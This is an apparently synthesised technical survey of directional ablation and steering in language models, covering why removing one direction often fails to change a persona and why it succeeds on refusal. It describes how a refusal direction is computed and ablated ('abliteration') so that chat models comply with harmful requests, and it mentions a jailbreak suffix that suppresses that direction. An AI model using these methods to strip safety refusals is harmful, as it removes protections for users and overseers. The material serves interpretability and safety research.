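# Removing one direction from a language model, and why it often fails to change a persona

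## How a direction is found and removed, and how removal can fail

Directional ablation edits a language model while it runs. A researcher chooses one direction in the space of the model's internal activations and subtracts the part of the activation along that direction at each step of the computation. If a behaviour depends on that direction, removing the direction should stop the behaviour. Activation steering instead adds a multiple of a vector to the activations, which should bring the behaviour out. Both methods require access to the model's internals but no retraining.

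Researchers use the two methods to study personas. A persona is the character a model displays, such as a chatbot's default Assistant, a role that a prompt sets, or a character that further training brings out. Adding a single vector can often shift a persona, but removing the same vector often leaves much of the persona in place or damages unrelated abilities. This is a problem for the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models represent high-level concepts as directions in activation space, at least in the simple version where each concept has one direction. It also matters to anyone who hopes to delete a bad trait from a model.

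### What the edits act on

A transformer, the usual architecture for language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries one long vector for each token through a stack of layers. This vector is the residual stream. In Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized open model, it has 4,096 entries. Each layer has two parts. Attention heads bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. The MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network) works on each token's vector separately. Neither part overwrites the stream; each computes an output and adds it. Writing h for the vector at one token as it enters a layer:

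after attention: h₁ = h + Attn(h and the vectors of all earlier tokens)

after the MLP: h₂ = h₁ + MLP(h₁)

The next layer receives h₂. After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token.

A component is an attention head, an MLP layer or part of an MLP layer, and a circuit is a set of components that together produce a behaviour. Components add their outputs to a shared sum, the residual stream, so a vector that one component adds stays there until something later cancels it. Ablation changes this sum but not the components that add to it, unless the researcher also edits their weights.

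Many experiments on personas start by fine-tuning the model. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute. It freezes each original weight matrix W and trains a low-rank addition BA, so the layer computes Wx + BAx. With rank one, B is a single column, and the addition's output at that layer is always a multiple of that column. Later layers can still turn this output into changes along many other directions.

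Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow harmful data, such as insecure code or bad medical advice. The fine-tuned model gives harmful answers to questions unrelated to code or medicine. A model organism is a model that researchers deliberately train to show such a behaviour so that they can study it.

Emergent misalignment is usually measured with two scores. In the version that *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes, a separate model rates each answer's alignment and coherence in whole numbers from 0 to 100. A low alignment score means the answer endorses harm, crime, deception or the subordination of humans. A low coherence score means the text is degraded, off topic or no answer at all. An answer counts as misaligned if its alignment is below 30 and its coherence is at least 50. *Semantic Containment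 as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) credits almost the same thresholds to earlier work by Betley and colleagues and by Turner and colleagues.

The coherence floor is important for ablation because ablation can break a model's language altogether, and judges score broken text unreliably. In *Centered Ablation*, Dang and Ngo (2026) gave 120 degenerate outputs from one ablated model to two standard safety classifiers. One classifier marked 1.7% of them as harmful and the other marked 98.3%. Without a floor, an evaluation could mistake the same broken outputs for fully safe or fully harmful behavior, depending on the classifier.

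### The difference of means, steering and ablation

The standard recipe needs two sets of inputs, one where the behaviour is present and one where it is absent. The researcher runs the model on both, records the residual stream at a fixed layer and token position, and averages. If μ₊ is the average with the behaviour present and μ₋ the average with it absent, the difference-of-means direction is

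d = (μ₊ − μ₋) / ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖

where the double bars stand for length, so that d has length one. Steering with strength c replaces an activation h by

h′ = h + c d

and directional ablation replaces it by

h′ = h − (h·d) d

The dot product h·d measures how much of d the activation contains, and after ablation h′·d is zero. Steering adds the same amount of d to every activation, whereas ablation removes however much each one contains. It leaves an activation at right angles to d unchanged and removes a lot from one with a large component along d, whether or not that component comes from the behaviour.

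Both formulas extend to several directions. A subspace is the span of a set of directions, and its rank is the number of independent directions in it. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) stacks k directions as the rows of a matrix V and forms the projection P = Vᵀ(VVᵀ)†V, where † denotes the pseudo-inverse, which works even when the directions overlap. Ablating the subspace replaces h with (I − P)h. When k = 1, this reduces to the single-direction formula.

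A researcher also has to decide where to make the edit. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, set a pattern that many later experiments follow. They add their vector at all token positions, but only at the layer it came from. They ablate it at every layer and every token position, both after attention and after the MLP. Ablation therefore edits the model's activations in more places than addition does, regardless of what the direction means.

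Ablation is applied at every layer because later layers can reintroduce d. If the edit happens only at layer 15, the vector that enters layer 16 has no component along d, but the heads and MLPs from layer 16 onwards can compute a new one from whatever else the stream contains. Ablating at all layers prevents this for d itself, but also removes anything unrelated that happens to lie along d at any depth. Arditi and colleagues show that a permanent change to the weights gives the same result. Replacing each matrix W that writes to the stream with W − d dᵀW prevents any component from writing along d.

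Ablation can also be limited to a single layer. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, edit one layer near the middle of the network at all tokens, so that no information can bypass the edit at that depth. They chose the layer by looking at the model's outputs. Poor choices either had no effect or made the model produce nonsense.

### Necessary, sufficient, and compared with what

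A direction is sufficient for a behaviour if adding it produces the behaviour, and necessary if removing it stops the behaviour. But removal experiments on personas come in two forms, which test different things.

| Edit | Model | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Add d | Normal | d is sufficient to produce the persona |
| Remove d | Changed, for example misaligned after fine-tuning | The changed behaviour depends on d |
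| Remove d | Normal | Losing d is enough to reproduce the change |

If a fine-tuned model gives malicious answers, ablating a "malicious" direction from it tests whether normal behaviour returns. Ablating an "Assistant" direction from the original model tests whether malice, or something else, appears when the Assistant is gone. Fine-tuning might have added a new vector to the residual stream, weakened an existing one, or both. If it only added a new one, ablation restores normal behaviour in the fine-tuned model but does nothing of interest in the original, so success in one row of the table doesn't imply success in another.

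Steering results in particular are weak evidence about removal, most simply because a model can have redundant parts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), a guide to experiments that swap activations between two runs of a model, gives the example of an OR gate, a component C that fires if either A or B is on. Switching on A is enough to turn on C, but switching off A changes nothing if B is still on. A persona that depended on such a gate would be easy to steer and hard to ablate. With an AND gate, C needs both inputs, so switching off A stops C, but switching on A alone does nothing. Such structures can occur in real transformers, for example as backup attention heads that do the same job in parallel. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, also notes that activations can be enough to restore a behaviour without being necessary for it.

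An edit can also produce a behaviour by a route that the model does not normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov et al., 2023) demonstrates this with a toy network. One hidden unit varies with the input but has no connection to the output. Another is connected to the output but stays dormant. A third normally produces the output. Suppose we replace the value along the diagonal direction between the disconnected and dormant units with the value from another input. The output changes just as if we had edited the third unit, because the edit carries variation from the disconnected unit into the dormant one, which then affects the output.

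Something similar happens in real models. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) re-examines measurements by Makelov and colleagues on a task where a language model must complete a sentence with the right name. Patching one misleading direction in an MLP layer had a larger effect than patching the layer's entire output. Patching the direction cut the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, while patching the entire output gave −8% on the same measure. Wu and colleagues have replied that such effects can still be meaningful, and the dispute is more about interpretation than the numbers. Likewise, steering a model into a persona with a vector does not show that the model uses that vector when it produces the persona unaided.

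Any edit may disturb a network, so researchers compare it with a random control, which applies the same intervention to a random direction or subspace of matched size. For ablation, this control is weaker than it looks because the two edits may remove very different amounts. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction accounts on average for 1/4,096 of an activation's squared length, so ablating it typically removes a component about 1.6% as long as the activation. Ablating a difference-of-means direction may remove far more. If only that ablation does damage, the cause may be how much it removed rather than what the direction represented.

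*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) shows how a random control can mislead for steering too. The study steers models with function vectors, which represent tasks such as mapping one kind of label to another, and compares each with one random and three other structured vectors of equal length. In a Llama model, the right vector had a normalised effect of 0.824 and the four comparison vectors scored between −0.316 and 0.085, which suggests that its effect is specific. In a Qwen model, the right vector scored 0.544, well above the random vector's 0.175 but below the three structured ones, which scored between 0.612 and 0.665. Directions taken from unrelated tasks or traits are a harder test than random ones, so beating only a random control is weak evidence that a persona direction is specific.

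### A direction that carries two things

The difference of means, d, includes everything that differs on average between the two sets of inputs. If the persona-present inputs also make the model reason more or write more formally, d will include that too.

A two-dimensional example makes the consequence exact. Let the horizontal axis stand for the persona and the vertical axis for general ability. Suppose the average activation is (3, 4) with the persona present and (0, 0) with it absent. The difference (3, 4) has length 5, so d = (0.6, 0.8). Now take an ordinary activation with no persona in it at all, (0, 5). Its component along d is 0 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 4, and ablation gives

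(0, 5) − 4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−2.4, 1.8)

General ability has fallen from 5 to 1.8, and the persona value has gone from 0 to −2.4. That value may represent the opposite of the persona, or it may be unlike anything the model has processed before. The edit does move the activation (3, 4) to (0, 0), so a researcher who checked only the persona score on persona prompts would call the edit a success.

Steering with the same d also changes the other quantity, but the harm is easier to miss. Adding 2d to (0, 5) gives (1.2, 6.6), which has some persona and more of the other quantity. Moderate steering adds to the activation's existing content without removing any, while ablating an entangled direction removes content in proportion to how much was there. Several persona vectors that overlap with refusal or general competence show this pattern.

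### A persona that travels in several directions

The opposite problem is that one direction can contain too little of the persona. Suppose that half of the prompts that evoke a persona put it in the stream as (4, 0) and the other half as (0, 4), and that the activation is (0, 0) when the persona is absent. Later layers read the persona as ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂), where ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The reading is 4 for both kinds of prompt.

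The average with the persona present is (2, 2), so d points along the diagonal, (0.71, 0.71). Ablating d from (4, 0) removes (2, 2) and leaves (2, −2), which the later layers read as 2 + 0 = 2. The other kind of prompt ends at (−2, 2), which they also read as 2. Half the signal therefore survives, even though d has been completely removed.

Steering works in the same toy model. Adding the mean difference (2, 2) to the neutral activation (0, 0) makes the later layers compute 2 + 2 = 4, the full persona. So d is sufficient but only half necessary, even though the model has no backup circuit or dormant pathway. This happens because d is the average of two directions, not either one. Ablating the whole rank-two subspace would remove the persona, but in this example it would also remove everything else.

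There is some evidence that the problem in this example may also occur in real models. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) examines the individual activation differences that are averaged to make a steering vector. Steering works better on every measure in the study when these differences point in similar directions, so that the average represents them well. If the directions vary, different training pairs are producing different directions for what is nominally one behaviour, and the average approximates that behaviour poorly.

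### What equal means guarantee

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves when removal prevents linear classifiers from telling classes of activations apart. A linear classifier computes Wx + b, a weighted sum of the activation's entries plus a constant. No such classifier can beat a constant guess, under any convex loss, exactly when all classes have the same mean activation.

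One half of the proof shows that if the class means are equal, no linear classifier can beat a constant guess. For a convex loss, Jensen's inequality makes the average loss over a class at least as large as the loss at the class's average prediction. Because the classifier is linear, that average prediction is the prediction at the class mean, so the classifier does no better than it would if every activation were replaced by its class mean. When the means are equal, this replacement turns all the activations into the same point, for which the best prediction is a constant. Conversely, if a constant guess is already optimal under cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, then the derivative of the loss with respect to W must be zero, which implies that the class means are equal.

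Plain directional ablation meets the condition at the layer and token position where the researcher measured d. The class means differ only along d, and the edit removes d. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, reaches the same goal with the smallest possible average change. It rescales the data so that the variance is equal in every direction, projects out what correlates with the concept, and undoes the rescaling:

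r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − E[X])

Here W is the rescaling matrix, W⁺ its pseudo-inverse, P the projection, and E[X] the overall mean.

The guarantee has limits even for linear scores. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that when the means are equal, a linear score can still be informative under AUROC, which measures how often a random positive case outranks a random negative one. Suppose all negative cases score 0, while a quarter of the positive cases score 3 and the rest score −1. Both means are 0, but the positive case ranks lower three times out of four, so reversing the score would rank the cases better than chance.

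Belrose and colleagues also fit their erasers one layer at a time. An edit at one layer changes the distribution of activations at all later layers, so erasers fitted separately on the clean model may fail when they run together. They therefore fit an eraser at the first layer, apply it, compute the next layer from the edited activations, and fit again. In a test on part-of-speech information (noun, verb and so on), this raised the loss of LLaMA 7B from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing a random subspace of the same rank left it at 0.69. A cruder eraser, which ignores correlations between features, raised it to 3.24. They note that using only the cruder eraser would have led them to overestimate how much the model depends on parts of speech. A persona experiment could make the same error if the direction it removes is entangled with other features.

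### How the behaviour survives anyway

Ablation can leave information that no linear classifier can use but the model's later layers can, because their MLPs contain nonlinear steps. In the example with (4, 0) and (0, 4), the persona-present activations after ablation are (2, −2) and (−2, 2). Their mean is (0, 0), the same as the mean with the persona absent, so no linear classifier can beat a constant guess. The ReLU reader still gets 2 when the persona is present and 0 when it is absent. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that, in general, nobody can edit a representation to defeat every nonlinear reader without destroying the representation, unless they know in detail how the data arose.

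This problem is worse when a persona's direction varies with context. The means being equalized are averages over the prompts in the researcher's sample, so a persona that uses a different direction in long conversations or in another language can survive an edit fitted on short English questions.

Attention can also let the persona survive the edit. When a model generates text, it stores intermediate results for the earlier tokens, and its attention heads read them at every new token. If the edit applies only to the answer's tokens, the stored results for the prompt still contain the persona intact, and the heads can retrieve it. If the edit applies to all tokens but only at layer 15, heads in the first fourteen layers have already moved information between tokens, perhaps in a form that does not lie along d, and later heads can use it.

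Later layers may also rewrite what an edit removed. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the stream. In five of seven open model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tends to write partly against the one before it, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 and values as low as −0.4. The cosine between two unrelated vectors with this many dimensions would rarely fall outside ±0.05. When the researchers doubled a layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed the contribution, the next layer sometimes wrote in the direction of the missing vector, especially in the early layers. They caution that removing a whole contribution puts the model in states that never occur in normal use, and that this compensation may come from a separate mechanism. They also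 studied whole layer outputs, so their results make it plausible that later layers rewrite a removed persona direction but don't demonstrate it.

The study belongs to an older line of work on self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) had a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model complete factual statements, such as which sport a person plays, and replaced the output of one layer at a time with that layer's output from other prompts. It then measured how much each later layer raised or lowered the logit of the model's top token. After the replacement, one later attention layer often raised this logit more than before, and late MLP layers, which normally lower it, lowered it less. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the model, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

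Wang and colleagues saw backup heads in GPT-2 Small in 2022 and suspected that they came from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network and so encourages spare capacity. McGrath and colleagues ruled that out as the general explanation because their model was trained without dropout. In their toy version of the effect, the output is y = x + f(x, u), where x normally equals the input u. If f is 0 when x = u and u otherwise, then setting x to zero leaves y unchanged, and a researcher doing an ablation study would wrongly conclude that x does nothing.

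It is unclear how far this carries over to directions, because McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers and left the question of whether features show the same effect for later work. Ablating d at all layers prevents the most obvious form of repair, in which a later layer writes d back, but it cannot prevent repair along other directions. So when removing a direction changes little, the direction may be unimportant, or it may matter in the intact model but have a substitute.

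### What to put where the component was

The ablation formula sets the component along d to zero. Zero does not necessarily mean absence, because activations are not spread evenly around the origin, and the model may never produce a value of zero along some directions. Researchers studying circuits encountered this problem early. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) lists three common practices, which are to replace an activation with zeros, with its mean over a dataset, or with its value on another input. Those who favor the third object that zeros and means both take the model too far from activations that can really occur.

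Marshall and colleagues apply the point to directions. They argue that a behaviour's typical level in a network is not "none" and that the zero vector has no special claim to be the neutral point. Their correction puts back the amount of d that is normal when the behaviour is absent:

h′ = h − (h·d) d + (μ₋·d) d

This edit is called affine ablation because it now has a constant term. It is mean-preserving in the sense that activations end up with the behaviour-absent class's average component along d. Adding α(μ₊ − μ₋) turns it into a steering method, where α = 0 corresponds to the behaviour-absent average and α = 1 to the behaviour-present average.

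Whether the model still works after ablation can depend on the correction. Marshall and colleagues tried to ablate refusal in Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, which is a recurrent network rather than a transformer. With plain ablation, the model produced strings of digits and word fragments. With the constant term, it wrote coherent text and no longer refused. The activations showed that plain ablation was a far stronger intervention in this model than in Llama 2. A model that produces nonsense gives little evidence about whether a direction is necessary for any behaviour, so a removal experiment that reports only a fall in the target behaviour leaves open the possibility that the model simply broke.

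The constant term does not fix entanglement. Suppose the two class means in the earlier example move up the ability axis by 10, to (3, 14) and (0, 10). The direction is still (0.6, 0.8). Plain ablation sends the ordinary activation (0, 10) to (−4.8, 3.6), which severely damages it. Affine ablation leaves (0, 10) unchanged and sends (3, 14) there too, as intended. But it sends an ordinary activation slightly higher on the ability axis, (0, 12), to (−0.96, 10.72), so normal variation in ability still changes the position on the persona axis.

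Dang and Ngo propose to change the direction instead. They compute the average direction of ordinary activations, here (0, 1), and project it out of d, which leaves the centred direction (1, 0). Ablating (1, 0) does not move (0, 10) or (0, 12). They tested this at the last layer of eight models, where activations do cluster far from the origin. On the three models they measured, the mean of ordinary activations had a cosine of 0.83 to 0.99 with the mean of all activations. On Gemma-2-9B, plain ablation made half of the outputs degenerate, while ablating the centred direction made 1% degenerate. On the three models with the largest overlap, the share of answers to ordinary requests that changed was 39 to 46 percentage points higher with the affine offset than with the centred direction. The offset had the stronger effect on refusal in some models, so there is a trade-off between the effect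 on refusal and the side effects on ordinary answers.

Their most telling result for personas comes from running the same procedure on happy, sad, angry and afraid writing. Full ablation moved the judged emotion by an average of 2.9 points. Subtracting three times the component removed 60% of the emotion's characteristic words, but it lowered the judged emotion by only 19 points and changed more than half of the answers to unrelated requests. The direction for anger turned out to promote closing quotation marks, which punctuate shouted dialogue, and removing it moved the anger into the narration. An edit at the last layer can only shift the scores of the next token and can't change what earlier layers have computed, so the result doesn't show what ablation in the middle of a network would do. A persona is more like a tone than like refusal, because it runs through the whole text, whereas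 a model largely settles whether to refuse in the first few tokens of an answer.

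## Refusal: the behaviour for which removing one direction works best

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and directional ablation removes this behaviour more reliably than any other that researchers have tried it on. Refusal is one habit of the default Assistant, not a persona, but it is the best available example of successful removal. Researchers still disagree about whether refusal depends on a single direction.

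### Thirteen models, one direction each

Arditi and colleagues tested 13 open chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3), with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the difference in mean activations between 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at every layer and at each formatting token between the user's instruction and the model's answer. Each combination of layer and token position gave one candidate vector.

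They then picked one candidate per model, using separate prompts. To score the candidates quickly, they looked only at the first token of the answer. Each model family starts its refusals with one or two typical tokens, such as the "I" of "I cannot". If P is the total probability of these tokens, the score is

log(P / (1 − P))

which is positive when a refusal is more likely than not. The winning vector was the one whose ablation lowered the score most on harmful prompts, subject to three conditions. Adding the vector had to push the score above zero on harmless prompts. Ablating it had to leave the model's next-token probabilities on harmless prompts almost unchanged. And the vector had to come from the first 80% of the layers, because close to the output a vector might work simply by blocking the word "I".

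Arditi and colleagues therefore searched for a direction that was both necessary and sufficient, and found one in all 13 models. They describe their result as an existence proof and don't claim that their method for finding the direction is the best.

On 100 new harmful requests, ablation cut the share of Llama 3 8B's answers containing a stock refusal phrase from 95% to 1%, and the share that a safety classifier judged safe from 97% to 15%. Removing one direction did nearly as much as fine-tuning the model on harmful answers, which brought these figures to 0% and 8%. Adding the vector made models refuse harmless requests. When asked for the health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B declined, saying that yoga can be dangerous. The permanent version of ablation has since spread under the name abliteration.

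The ablated Llama 3 8B could still write out a refusal sentence when asked to, so the edit did not work by blocking particular words. The model's answers to a sample of harmless requests were almost the same as before the edit, and preliminary experiments showed no change in its chat personality.

Some evidence suggests that models also use this direction when nobody is editing them. Arditi and colleagues studied a string of nonsense text that makes Qwen 1.8B comply with harmful requests when added after them. Adding the string reduced the activations' similarity to the refusal direction to about the level of harmless requests, while a random string of the same length had no such effect. The eight attention heads that normally write most strongly along the direction also shifted their attention from the request to the string. Changing the text alone changed both the activations along the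 direction and the behaviour. This partly answers the worry that an edit can produce a behaviour by a route the model never normally takes, though the test covered only one string and one small model.

### The cost to truthfulness

Removing the direction left the models' general ability mostly intact. Across standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, scores fell by less than one percentage point on average, and most differences were within the noise. The largest exception was Qwen 7B, whose score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 48.1% to 41.8%.

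All 13 models, however, did worse after ablation on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. Their scores fell by between 1.0 and 5.9 points, and by 3.2 on average. When asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the original Llama 3 8B replied that there was no conclusive evidence that UFOs were alien ships. The ablated model offered reasons why a government might keep it secret.

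Arditi and colleagues point out that the benchmark covers misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracy theories, which are close to what models refuse to discuss. Correcting a false premise and declining a request are also both ways of resisting what the user has asked for, and the direction may represent some of each. Arditi and colleagues say they don't know what the direction means, and that it could represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. They also found that it separates harmful from harmless prompts in four base models, which have had no chat training and don't refuse. Chat training may therefore have linked refusal to something the model already represented.

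According to *Minionese* (2026), a benchmark of safety across languages, Zhao and colleagues (2025) later found one direction for harmfulness at the last token of the instruction and another for refusal at the tokens after it. A model could still represent a request as harmful after a jailbreak had stopped it from refusing. So removing refusal does not necessarily remove whatever the model uses to recognise harm.

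The choice of direction also affects how much truthfulness the model loses. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found the direction by optimisation instead of averaging. They started with a random vector and adjusted it by gradient descent until ablating it made the model answer harmful requests and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. A third term in the objective penalised any change that ablation caused on harmless requests. In seven models, ablating the difference-of-means direction lowered TruthfulQA scores by 3.0 to 8.3 points, while ablating the optimised direction lowered them by 1.8 to 4.4. On average, the drop was 40% smaller with the optimised direction. Some of the damage therefore came from other content that averaging had mixed into the direction. The remaining drop may mean that refusal and truthfulness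 share something in these models, or only that a still better direction exists.

### Where one direction does less

The system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the conversation, can undo much of the effect of removing the direction. Arditi and colleagues gave the edited models 159 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark. Without a system prompt, the edited Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of them. With its default system prompt, an instruction to be safe and avoid harmful content, the rate was 22.6%. In the 70B version, the rate fell from 62.9% to 4.4%. The rate for Qwen 7B barely changed, even with Llama 2's system prompt.

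They tried 12 system prompts on both 7B models to see whether the wording explained this. The average rate of harmful answers was 30.0% in Llama 2 (standard deviation 23.3 points) and 76.7% in Qwen (5.9 points). Llama 2 seems to respond more to system prompts in general, and it also seems able to give a safe answer without the ablated direction when instructed to in the prompt. This matters for personas because many come from instructions in the prompt.

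Results on small models vary too. An informal comparison of seven models, with another language model as the judge, computed a refusal direction at each layer and checked how similar the directions were across layers. In Qwen 1.8B, the directions changed little from around layer 14 onward, and ablating the best one made the model comply with about 91% of harmful requests. In Llama 3.2 1B, each layer's direction resembled only those of nearby layers, and ablating the best one gave 21% compliance. Ablating a subspace built from four layers' directions raised this to 36%.

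The four directions clearly missed most of what produces refusal in Llama 3.2 1B, because 36% is still low. A better single direction might have done as well, so the result doesn't show that refusal in this model is spread over several dimensions. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since the larger Llama 3.2 3B did worse, at about 15%.

### Cones of refusal directions

The main challenge to the single-direction account comes from Wollschläger and colleagues, who searched for whole regions of activation space in which every direction controls refusal. They call such a region a concept cone. It consists of every combination of a few basis vectors with no negative weights:

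r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ ≥ 0 and at least one above zero

The basis vectors have length one and stand at right angles to each other. With two of them, the cone is a quarter of a plane, and with three it is the corner of a room, extended without limit. The weights can't be negative because adding −b₁ would push the model away from refusal. (For ablation the sign makes no difference, since removing a direction also removes its opposite.)

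To find a cone, they start with random basis vectors and repeatedly sample directions from the region between them. They score the samples and the basis vectors by the same three goals as before, adjust the basis to improve the scores, and make the basis vectors perpendicular again. To test the finished cone, they draw 256 directions from it and ablate each one separately.

They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. But as the dimension rose, more of the sampled directions had only a weak effect. In the Qwen family this happened faster in small models, possibly because larger models have more room. The residual stream has 5,120 entries in the 14B model and 1,536 in the 1.5B model.

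Five directions at right angles need not be five separate mechanisms, because removing one can change the others at later layers. At a single layer, removing one leaves the others exactly as they were, but the next layer computes something new from the edited activation. Suppose the activation is (3, 2) and the next layer adds ReLU(x₁) to the second entry, which normally gives (3, 5). If we ablate the first axis beforehand, the layer receives (0, 2) and adds nothing, so the second entry ends at 2 instead of 5.

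Wollschläger and colleagues optimised a second refusal direction in Gemma 2 2B, at right angles to the difference-of-means direction, then ablated each in turn on 128 harmful requests. Ablating either direction also weakened the other in later layers.

They therefore propose a stricter test, representational independence. Two directions pass if ablating either one leaves the activations' cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer. By training for this property, they found several directions that were nearly independent of the difference-of-means direction and of each other. Each reduced refusal far more than a random direction did, although those found later were weaker. In Gemma 2 2B, each direction added to a joint ablation increased its effect, and ablating four or more worked better than ablating the difference-of-means direction. Combining difference-of-means directions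 from several layers did not produce a similar improvement.

An optimiser may find a direction that works only because the edit forces the model into an unusual state. To check for this, the researchers searched for input text that suppressed the first of the independent directions. The strings they found suppressed it without any edit to the model, and made the model comply 36% of the time, about as often as ablating the direction did. But the search also rewarded compliance directly, so the similar compliance rates are only suggestive.

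### Why a cone does not call for several cuts

A cone counts as successful if ablating any single direction in it reduces refusal. Finding one therefore shows that there are many ways to choose the one direction to remove, and does not prove that removing one direction is insufficient.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose harmless requests put the activation at (0, 0), harmful ones put it at (3, 3), and the model refuses whenever x₁ + x₂ is above 4. Ablating the first axis moves a harmful request to (0, 3), and ablating the second moves it to (3, 0). The sum is 3 in both cases, so the model answers. Ablating any direction between the axes leaves a sum of 3 or less, so the model answers then too. Adding 5 units of any of these directions to (0, 0) gives a sum of at least 5, so the model refuses a harmless request. The quarter-plane between the axes is therefore a refusal cone,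 and ablating any one direction in it is enough to stop the model from refusing harmful requests.

Suppose a more blatant request puts the activation at (6, 6). Ablating one axis leaves a sum of 6, and the model still refuses. Ablating both axes stops the refusal, so a researcher who tested only the axes would correctly report that removing several directions does more. But ablating the single diagonal direction also brings the sum to zero. To show that removal needs several dimensions, a study has to show that no single direction is enough, and comparing a few candidates can't show that.

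This example can't explain everything that Wollschläger and colleagues found. Its difference-of-means direction is the diagonal, and removing a direction at right angles to the diagonal would not affect refusal. Their independent directions did affect it, which suggests that refusal in Gemma 2 2B has more than one route. They note that they trained all their directions towards the same target answers, generated with the difference-of-means direction, so the search may have missed mechanisms that differ more. Overall, there is fairly good evidence that refusal has several routes, but only weak evidence that removing it takes several directions.

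### Different reasons for refusing

Models also decline requests that are not dangerous, for example because they cannot draw a picture or because the question leaves out necessary information. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B for 11 categories of refusal, including hate speech, crime and requests like these. In Gemma, most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.4 to 0.6. The directions for hate speech and crime were nearly parallel, at 0.92, while the direction for incomplete requests was almost at right angles to the one for harmless requests that sound dangerous. Directions computed from different prompts in the same category had a similarity of at least 0.95, so sampling noise does not explain these differences.

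Steering with each of the 11 directions, however, had similar effects. At the strength used in the main comparison, every direction made Gemma refuse at least 92% of harmful requests and at least 93% of harmless ones. Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions act as a single control for whether the model refuses. The results are similar partly because steering this strong makes the model refuse nearly everything. At less than a third of that strength, Gemma still refused 91% to 99% of harmful requests, depending on the direction, but its refusals of harmless ones ranged from 38% to 82%. Joad and colleagues acknowledge that the directions remain distinguishable at moderate strength, although all of them show a similar trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones.

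The directions differed more in the reasons the model gave for refusing. When the researchers steered Gemma with the direction from questions that treat the model as human, it cited its own limitations in every refusal. With the crime direction, it cited safety or ethics in 88% of refusals. In Llama, the reasons depended less on the direction, and the first direction also most often produced refusals on safety grounds.

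On 227 requests that Gemma normally refuses, ablating most of the category directions individually removed under 2% of refusals, and the best removed 14%. A single direction built from clear-cut refusals across the categories removed 81%. It removed 97% of refusals on safety and policy grounds but only 41% where the request was unclear or beyond the model's abilities. Removing one direction therefore stops nearly all of what people usually mean by refusal, but other ways of declining depend partly on something else.

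The directions that gave results from 2% to 81% were all differences of means from the same model, and differed only in the prompts used to compute them. Even when the prompts were an even mixture of the categories, directions in Qwen 7B removed anywhere from 17% to 64% of refusals, depending on which prompts the researchers happened to draw. So when a persona survives the removal of one direction, the first possibility to rule out is that the researcher picked a poor direction.

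To explain why such different directions steer alike, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, networks that express an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. For each category, they ranked features by how much more often they were active on refused requests than on answered ones. At a middle layer of Gemma, any two categories shared 77% to 98% of their top 1,000 features. They infer that refusal has a common core, plus more specialised features that shape its style. They compared ten of the 11 categories with the same pool of harmless prompts, which probably raises the overlap somewhat.

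Prakash and colleagues (2026) studied refusal features that stay dormant until earlier features are suppressed, so even refusal appears to have backup mechanisms.

### One decision against a lasting manner

Removing one direction works well on refusal, though it often fails on personas. None of these studies compares the two directly, so any explanation of the difference is an inference from how refusal behaves.

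One likely reason is that refusal is mostly determined at the start of an answer. Arditi and colleagues could tell harmful from harmless prompts just from the probability that the first token would begin a refusal. If an edit lowers that probability enough, the model starts to comply, and each later token continues a compliant text, even if some of the refusal signal remains. A sarcastic character, by contrast, can show in any sentence, so if half the signal survives ablation, the reader may still see a good deal of sarcasm.

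The edited Qwen 72B sometimes wrote that it could not help with a request and then outlined what the user had asked for. A model that refuses at the start of a response can therefore still provide the content.

Refusal may also suit ablation because ordinary activations contain little of the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues compared ablating the direction with subtracting a fixed amount of it, and found that both stopped refusals about equally well. But on Llama 3 8B's own harmless answers, ablation raised the loss (a measure of how badly the model predicts the text) only from 0.195 to 0.213, while subtraction raised it to 0.441. They explain that ablation moves harmful activations towards harmless ones without moving the harmless ones far. The default Assistant is present in nearly every conversation, so there would be no comparable set of activations that ablating its direction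 would leave largely unchanged.

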